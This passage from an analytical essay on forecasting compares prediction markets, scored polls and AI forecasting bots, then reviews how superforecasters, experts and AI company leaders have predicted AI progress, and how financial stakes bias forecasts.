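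The percentages also depend on what each exchange chose to list. A contract on whether the Democrats would win by between 6% and 7% was very likely to lose, so an exchange with many such contracts would get many easy predictions right. Kalshi's head of media relations objected to the measure itself, telling DL News in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* that the true measure of accuracy is calibration, on which Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a forecaster could also be perfectly calibrated by giving the base rate every day.

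Clinton replied that accuracy mattered less to the paper than its finding that the exchanges priced the same contracts differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders were responding to political news, the prices should have moved together. On Polymarket, 58% of the national presidential markets tended to reverse one day's movement the next. One trader there, known as Théo, had $42 million staked on a Republican victory and at one point held more than 20% of the "yes" shares on Donald Trump. Trump won, but the price may have depended heavily on one person's opinion.

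Other studies of the same election are more favorable to the real-money markets. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, estimated how much each of nine betting platforms contributed to lasting changes in the price they shared. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85%. This contradicts Clinton and Huang less than it might seem to, because a market can overreact from day to day and still be the first to reflect new information.

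Cash markets also did well against statistical models built on opinion polls. In the national race, every market forecast examined in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) was more accurate than every poll-based model. Kalshi also beat all the models in the state and Senate races, but not on control of the House. Someone who bet against Kalshi's House prices using the model from the polling website FiveThirtyEight would have made 32 cents per dollar. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were also less accurate, which the paper attributes to weak incentives.

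All of these results come from one election, and the seven states are not independent tests because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states. A forecaster who leaned towards Trump would have gained in many contests at once, whether from insight or luck.

### Asking people instead of having them trade

Comparisons between websites can't easily separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people who choose to use it. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) addressed this by randomly assigning people to forecasting methods. More than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Some traded in a market, and the rest stated probabilities, alone or in teams. The organisers ranked the traders by earnings and the others by Brier score.

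The market price was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people with good records, then adjusted the combined forecast to correct its calibration. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open for a long time.

A market does some of this automatically, because traders update the price and successful traders have more to bet with. The experiment suggests that an organiser with good records can do the same at least as well without any trading. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the analysis excluded superforecasters, so they can't explain the result.

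In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), Dana, Atanasov and colleagues had the same people trade on geopolitical events and report what they believed. Combining the reports with the market prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders knew things that the prices did not reflect. One possible reason is that trading on a small disagreement with the price is hardly worth the trouble, while typing in a number takes a few seconds.

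A Metaculus employee compared the site's scored poll with Manifold's play-money market on 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Neither crowd was betting cash. Metaculus had the better average Brier score, 0.084 against 0.107, and was ahead on 48 of the questions.

The difference is statistically significant, but the test favored Metaculus in several ways. The person running the bot chose questions to suit his own taste and Metaculus users' interests. Many were about the war in Ukraine, so a few events may have decided many of the answers. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on most of the questions. The result is some evidence that a scored poll can beat a play-money market, and better evidence that a question with many forecasters beats a copy with few. It doesn't support the idea that either site would do better with real money.

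### Why play money might work, and where it goes wrong

Hypermind gives every new trader the same amount of play money and never tops it up. According to Servan-Schreiber, poor forecasters therefore drop out, while good ones make money and gain influence. In the earlier example, where two traders finished a question with 133 and 67 euros, the winner's forecast would have two thirds of the weight in the next price. If the site topped the loser back up to 100, that share would fall to 57%.

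In cash markets, a person's influence also depends on wealth from outside the market. A losing bettor with a good salary can deposit more, and someone who inherits a fortune can move prices without having made a good forecast. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues gave this as a reason play money might weight opinions better. Rosenbloom and Notz reached the opposite conclusion by much the same reasoning, because they thought losers run out of money in cash markets but stay in play-money ones.

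There is little evidence for the mechanism. NewsFutures gave refills of play money to traders who ran low, yet its football forecasts were about as accurate as those of TradeSports. Some of its best traders built up 20,000 times their starting allowance, so refills evidently didn't stop influence from concentrating. They may even have helped concentrate it, because they gave good traders a steady supply of people to win from.

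The Hollywood Stock Exchange provides a more direct test. If influence passes to accurate traders, its forecasts should have improved as the game went on. Gruca and colleagues checked 568 films released between 1999 and 2002 and found no such trend. The average error in predicting the opening weekend was 37% in the first year, 30% in the second, 33% in the third and 36% in the last. They attribute this to the game's growth from about 350,000 traders in 1999 to more than a million by 2003, with newcomers diluting the influence of experienced players. A growing site keeps issuing new money to people without a record, which has much the same effect as refills. None of these studies compares a site that gives refills with a similar one that doesn't, so they don't establish whether Hypermind's rule is what makes it accurate.

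Anyone can open a market on Manifold about almost anything, including their own life. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, examined 6,150 markets in which people asked whether they would achieve a personal goal, such as going to the gym three times in a week. People met these goals 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. For a comparison group of markets on outside events, such as elections and technology releases, the gap was 0.9 points.

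Markets on outside events and markets on personal goals diverged within a day of trading. Most markets of both kinds opened at the default of 50%. On outside events, traders moved the price down towards the rate at which such things usually happen. On personal goals they barely moved it, a difference of 3.6 points. They seem to have forgotten about base rates when judging personal goals. Markets about outcomes the person wouldn't want, such as a relapse, were not overpriced.

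The person in question had most of the missing information. The creator's trades accounted for 38% of the price's eventual movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% in markets on outside events. Subtracting the average bias hardly helped, because the main problem was that prices were not very informative and didn't separate the people who would succeed from those who would fail. A correction that Chen and colleagues learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%.

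Many Manifold markets also have few traders. The typical market on an outside event had 12 besides its creator. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which randomly placed trades on Manifold affected prices for weeks, and affected them more in markets with fewer traders. On a cash exchange with plenty of money in it, somebody would probably have made a profit by correcting the prices much sooner.

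A broader claim about Manifold turned out to be unreliable. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* estimated that prices three days after opening were about 8 points too high on average, but it left out every market that lasted less than a week. A question like "Will this happen by December?" can close early if the event happens, but usually has to stay open until the deadline if it doesn't. Leaving out the short markets therefore removes events that happened and makes the remaining prices look too high. The author decided to withdraw the post after a reader pointed out the general problem.

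### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many ordinary questions, and they gain nothing from being right. The developers who choose and tune them may gain a good deal from accurate forecasts. In the first Metaculus tournament of 2026, for example, outside developers competed for $50,000 in prizes.

Metaculus compares the ten best bots in each tournament with ten of its professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the professionals' probability. Zero means the two groups are level, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which means that the professionals typically gave the right answer about 22% more probability than the bots did. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026),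 reporting for Metaculus in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives their summer score as −0.26, which is a statistical tie (p = 0.935).

In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, bots held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

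That may be weaker evidence than it looks that accuracy doesn't require a stake, because AI systems can read what other people think, including prices set by traders with money at risk. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, can be used to estimate how much this helps. Half of its 500 questions in each round come from prediction sites, and forecasters see the site's current probability along with the question. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, made by Cassi AI, ranked above them on the questions from prediction sites.

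The superforecasters in this comparison answered once, in July 2024, and the institute warns that its extrapolation from that date grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how Good Judgment uses them. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells superforecasters' services. *Not So Fast* also points out that the forecasts of one AI model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had seen. A program that repeated the prices with small changes would produce the same figure.

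*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, then compared every forecaster on the benchmark with the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests, since a few of the 527 will look better than the market by luck. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close.

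Dominus overstates this result by describing it as a loss to the price the forecasters saw. The benchmark scores entries against the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the question. The newer price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older one. Dominus also ran a fairer comparison, though without a significance test. It found that about a quarter of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did better than someone who had copied the older price. The other 204 did no better, and many did worse.

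The institute's own basic AI models answered the same questions with and without seeing the market price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores 50, their typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools and other aids of the leading systems, so the leading systems probably forecast better without the price than these scores suggest.

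Unpaid programs may get their accuracy from traders who have real money at stake. The clearest case is a Financial Times test, described by Good Judgment, in which an AI system forecast American interest-rate decisions as well as the market but no better. The system wrote that for one forecast it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which are based on those traders' prices.

ForecastBench takes its questions from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a forecasting programme at the research organisation RAND. Only Polymarket uses real money. A program that copies the probability on a Metaculus question is using volunteers' forecasts, although the volunteers may have looked at Polymarket first.

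The other half of the benchmark consists of questions about published statistics, such as share prices and economic indicators, for which ForecastBench supplies no crowd forecast. By July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the 2024 superforecasters on these questions, so at least some of the programs' skill does not come from copying a crowd forecast supplied with the question. But the institute thinks these questions may suit AI systems, because answering them well depends largely on looking up data and working out base rates.

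Another way to test whether AI models know more than the market is to have them trade with real money, because a trader can't profit by agreeing with the price. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), a group of models did this from 9 February to 9 March and lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. One month is a short trial, and newer models may do better.

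## How outsiders' forecasts about AI have turned out

The comparisons so far mostly involve sport, elections and interest rates. Enough forecasts about AI can now be checked to see how accurate people with little at stake have been. They usually expected AI to improve, but more slowly than it did.

### The 2022 tournament

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

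By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The table shows how likely each group thought four of the AI results were, as given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
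| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, but this is closer to one result than to four, because the outcomes all depended on the same advances in language models. Any group that expected those advances to come quickly, for good reasons or bad, would have beaten the other group on all of them.

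Optimism made the experts' forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, but both groups seem to have expected more from their own field than the superforecasters did, and in AI this made the experts more accurate.

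Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The largest gap between any two groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but there was no sign that it beat the trend line. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. AI test scores change faster, so the rules may be less accurate for AI than this comparison suggests. A forecast can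 also be less accurate than a trend line and still be informative.

### Does a good record identify the right view of extinction?

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 in time to use it. One substitute is to give more weight to the long-range forecasts of people who do well on questions that settle soon. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gave this as one of three reasons to prefer superforecasters' relatively low estimates of catastrophic risk, though it called the evidence on track records "scant". In one study it relied on, superforecasters and academics were about equally accurate in their best guesses about the effects of various interventions, but superforecasters gave better ranges.

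In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-run risks. The tournament therefore gives readers little reason to dismiss either a high or a low estimate of extinction risk on the grounds that good forecasters disagree with it.

The test was not very sensitive, however. With 169 people, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, and a score based on 38 questions depends a good deal on luck, which pulls any real correlation towards zero. Few of those questions were about AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

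Superforecasters do not always give lower estimates of danger than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey on the chance that AI will cause, by 2050, an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert said 62%.

### A one-year survey

One-year forecasts have gone better, at least on test scores. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later analysed the answers with the organisers. The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents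 had no obvious financial stake in the answers, but many had careers in AI and strong opinions about it.

| Subject | Value at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
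| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

In every row except the last, the median forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change would have been. The median for Cybench, a hacking test, was 20 points too low. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing their results because high scores would attract scrutiny.

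The median revenue forecast was too low for two reasons. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

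The respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. They put the chance of an increase at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. On weapons, many respondents correctly doubted that models would devise truly new threats, but they also doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 could give such help.

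People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. As in the XPT, we therefore can't use accuracy to tell whose long-run view to trust.

### LEAP

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute plans to survey participants monthly for at least three years, repeating some questions to see how opinions change. It gives them background information and a recent baseline, states in advance how it will settle most questions, and bases part of their pay on a proper scoring rule.

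The institute will settle a few questions by asking the panel itself to vote in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the 23% experts gave for "rapid progress" is therefore a predicted share of votes, not a probability.

LEAP's experts have very different stakes in how AI turns out. Some work at leading AI companies, while others study economics or policy. If these stakes strongly affected forecasts, the industry group's forecasts should differ from the others'. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four groups of experts were small and rarely statistically significant. But only 57 people from an industry list of 1,640 took part, and people willing to spend time on a public-interest survey may not be typical of their colleagues.

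Several LEAP forecasts are already out of date. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. However, a reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

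In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

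These examples exaggerate the panel's errors. A forecast for December can turn out to be too low by May, but nobody can show that it was too high until December has passed. Any early list of failures will therefore consist mostly of underestimates. The olympiad question in the XPT has a similar problem. It asked for the year of the first gold medal, so it could settle early only if the medal came early. LEAP may also have overestimated some things. Its experts expected self-driving cars to provide 7% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while its superforecasters expected 2%, and it is too soon to know who was closer.

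FrontierMath is a fairer test because the forecast had a fixed date that has passed. In summer 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted a top score of 31% by the end of the year. The AI Digest respondents had predicted 40% about half a year earlier, and the result was 40.7%. So newsletter readers were more accurate than a panel of prominent experts who had more recent information. But the two groups started from different baselines. The institute told its panel that the best score so far was 19%, while AI Digest's figure was 24%, and both medians were about two thirds higher than the baseline. The median LEAP expert also gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%, so a result of 40.7% was not very surprising.

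Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a similar conclusion about the past 18 months. By his count, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says his own forecasts were also too slow.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked whether AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts. Experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

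AI produced solutions to two of the problems within about 15 months. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The volunteers who maintain Lean, the language the proof is written in, confirmed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

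The proofs show that AI can help solve a Millennium problem, and they came much sooner than most panellists expected, but they don't automatically settle LEAP's question for 2027. Its rules require credible reports from the Clay institute that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one with substantial AI assistance. Clay's own rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication, survive for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, so no proof from 2026 can qualify by the end of 2027. If LEAP's organisers insist on formal recognition, the answer will be no and the median expert's forecast of 10% will score an excellent 0.01, but if they accept an earlier statement from Clay, the answer could be yes, in which case the forecast will score 0.81.

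Formal recognition by 2030 is possible but not certain, since the only prize so far came more than seven years after the solution was published. It is very likely by 2040. If people contributed to a solution, a panel of five mathematicians must also judge that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. That could be difficult for Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it.

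Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% was low because he thought Clay could not act in time, not because he had a low opinion of AI. Some other panellists may have given low numbers for the same reason, so it is hard to tell how wrong they were about AI itself.

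In November 2025, 230 forecasters on Metaculus put the probability at 38% for isinlor's (2020) question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* A play-money market on Manifold, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, stood at 31% in July 2025. The volunteers and token traders were more optimistic than LEAP's paid experts were for 2030, but the questions differ too much to credit either group with better judgement.

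A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability…* (2024), also requires publication in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The Riemann proof fits it poorly because Alpöge guided much of the work. OpenAI's agents are a better candidate. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 39% chance that an AI system would meet the question's requirements before 2030. By June 2026, a few months before the Navier–Stokes proof, their estimate had fallen to 26.5%. Only 17 people had answered, so one or two new forecasters may have caused the change.

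### Stakes, information or base rates

A lack of rewards for accuracy can't be the main reason for these errors, because the organisers of the XPT and LEAP both offered them. In the XPT, both superforecasters and experts could earn these rewards, yet the experts gave the AI results two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

Larger rewards might still have led forecasters to do more research. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about seven minutes per question in a six-question survey. Superforecasters spent 90 minutes but usually predicted slightly less progress than the experts. More time did not by itself lead people to forecast the faster progress that proved right.

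Missing information clearly mattered in some cases, such as the outdated revenue figure. Mayland's forecast for 2030 was about twice the panel's median, largely because the head of Google DeepMind had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem. Mayland thought some panellists might never have seen the statement. Others may have discounted it. One wrote that a solution seemed far away despite "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". OpenAI published first, but the timing was nearly right.

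The experts also seem to have relied on base rates. Many panellists who gave low numbers noted that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more is about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' medians were 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, because people like round numbers, but it would also fit if the typical expert had started from the historical rate and assumed that AI would change it very little before 2030. For 2040 the same calculation gives 46%, so the experts' median of 60% allows for some acceleration.

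These explanations overlap. In the earlier example, a forecaster whose reward was too small to justify 20 euros' worth of research fell back on the base rate. Low stakes, ignorance and a conservative forecast can all be parts of the same mistake, and researchers can't separate them using a survey that records only the final number.

A randomised experiment could separate the effect of stakes on AI forecasts from the effect of access to information. Organisers would give the same AI questions to one pool of forecasters, paying half a flat fee and offering the other half a substantial reward for accuracy. Within each half, some would get a briefing on recent results and others would have to look for themselves. If the reward helped only people without the briefing, that would suggest stakes work by making people look things up. If the briefing helped and the reward did not, the problem would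 be access to information. To test reliance on base rates, the organisers could also show some participants a chart of recent AI progress and others the long-run historical frequency, then see how far each group's answers moved.

The experiment would have to run for several years and cover more than AI test scores. Those scores tend to rise together, so a single good year for AI would favor whichever group had forecast higher scores, whatever its reasons.

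## Forecasts by AI companies and their staff

People who work at AI companies see new models and sales figures before anyone else, which should make them better forecasters than LEAP's panel. They also tend to own shares, and they need customers and investors to believe in their products. An executive's forecast may come true because of private information, or fail because the executive was trying to sell something, hoping for the outcome or mistaken.

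### The leaders' record

Leaders of AI companies often talk about the future but rarely give a probability and a date. The table lists eight forecasts that are specific enough to check at least roughly. It also gives the answer from LEAP's experts where they were asked a similar question.

| Who and when | Forecast | Result by December 2026 | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025 | Wrong | – |
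| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), January 2025 | His company is close to solving a Millennium problem | AI produced solutions to two, but at OpenAI and Anthropic | 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 | 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that progress was "rapid" |
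| Sam Altman (OpenAI), February 2025 | An OpenAI model may be the best competitive programmer by the end of the year | Roughly right | – |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Revenue of $12 billion in 2027 | Much too low | – |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | Wrong | – |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | Open until 2030 | White-collar employment 2% higher by 2030 |
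| Altman, November 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue passes $20 billion by the end of the year | About right | – |

Amodei's forecast about code is the most instructive miss. In October 2025 he said that it had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a year later Anthropic put the share of its merged code written by its model Claude at over 80%. Infobae, citing the company's securities filing, reported more than 90% for September 2026. The measures may differ, but Amodei's forecast, which was about code in general, seems to have been early even for his own company, where he could tell engineers to use Claude.

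Altman's forecast about programming was more accurate. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set at the world finals of the main university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. His revenue forecast was easier than it looks, because he made it with less than two months of the year left and could see the sales figures.

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its central forecast. The Information reported in February 2025 that the company's central projection for 2027 was $12 billion and its most optimistic one $34.5 billion. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures published alongside EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). That is an annual rate of nearly $33 billion, already close to the optimistic projection for 2027. Companies raising money have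 a reason to exaggerate, but they also have a reason to choose targets they can beat.

Musk's record is the worst of the four. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, and there were none. He has since put the chance that AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%. He will owe nothing if that forecast is wrong, though its Brier score will be close to 1, the worst possible.

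These eight forecasts can't be scored properly, because most have no probability attached and journalists repeat striking predictions more often than dull ones. On this limited evidence, the leaders did reasonably well at predicting things their companies measure, but they expected AI to match people across the board too soon. That fits Todd's judgement that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

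Forecasters with no AI product to sell have had much the same pattern of hits and misses as AI companies, so inside knowledge and self-interest may not explain it. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published a detailed scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project found that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion it had forecast. It had also predicted a score of 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Overall, measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Anyone in early 2025 who expected fast progress would probably have been right about revenue and too early about much else, whether or not they owned shares in an AI company.

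### Forecasters who gain from optimism

Researchers need to compare forecasters with similar information but different stakes to isolate how a stake affects forecasts. Stock analysts come close to meeting this condition, because many follow the same company but only some work for a bank that the company pays.

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations*, compared analysts whose banks had handled a company's share sale with analysts who had no such tie. The analysts with ties made more favourable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth, but their forecasts of earnings, which the company would soon publish, were not generally higher. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, found that shares recommended by the underwriting bank's analysts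 later performed worse than shares recommended by other analysts.

Some of this may be selection, because a company about to sell shares can pick a bank whose analysts already like it. But selection alone doesn't obviously explain why the earnings forecasts weren't skewed too. It seems more likely that the conflicted analysts favoured their clients mainly where a mistake would take years to show. If AI executives are similar, a forecast of next quarter's revenue deserves more trust than one of what AI will do by 2030.

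Investors seem to have understood some of this, including that a statement against the speaker's interest carries extra information. Share prices fell further when the lead bank's analyst rated a company "hold" than when an independent analyst did, presumably because investors guessed the bank's analyst meant "sell".

Analysts might not believe their own optimistic forecasts, but a financial interest can also change what people sincerely expect. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), Guy Mayraz showed participants a chart of past prices and asked them to predict a later one. Everyone earned a bonus for accuracy. They also received a payment that rose with the price for some participants and fell with it for others. Those who would gain from a high price predicted significantly higher prices. Because Mayraz assigned the stakes, any other differences between the two groups were due to chance.

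A participant who wanted to limit risk should have skewed their prediction in the opposite direction. Someone who loses money when the price is low would want the accuracy bonus in that case, and so should predict a lower price than they expect. This is the distortion in Tsakas's example of the paralysed husband, but the participants' wishes had a stronger effect on their predictions.

Paying more for accuracy did not reduce the bias. The bias was smaller on charts that left participants less uncertain, which suggests that wishful thinking is strongest when there is little evidence, as is the case for AI in the 2030s. Simmons and Massey's *Is Optimism Real?* (2012) found a similar bias among American football fans, who were much more likely than neutral participants to predict a win for their own team, even when a correct answer would earn them $50.

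Mayraz's result is hard to apply to AI companies because the participants got their stakes at random, while people who found or join an AI company often do so because they already expect AI to matter enormously. Holding shares in AI would therefore correlate strongly with expecting rapid progress even if the shares had no effect on anyone's judgement.

### Surveys of staff

LEAP allows a rough comparison of industry forecasters with other experts, and their forecasts differed little. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the excess of 12 isn't strong evidence that the groups differ, because the same people answered many related questions.

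That is evidence against a large effect of working in the industry in general. It is much weaker evidence about the leading companies, because only 20 of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and a moderate bias among so few people could easily go unnoticed. The panel's median forecasts were also far more cautious than those of the companies' leaders, so the leaders may not be typical of their industry.

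Anthropic's staff expect far more of AI than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed 1,334 of them and 10,980 American adults in August 2026. 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. These are shares of people, so someone who thinks the chance is 55% counts the same as someone who is certain. More than half of staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle four fifths or more of the work they do now. Only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs.

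The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that they had similar views of what AI can do now. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was nearly the same. Sacher and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different experience of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public reported that tasks took a quarter of the usual time or less.

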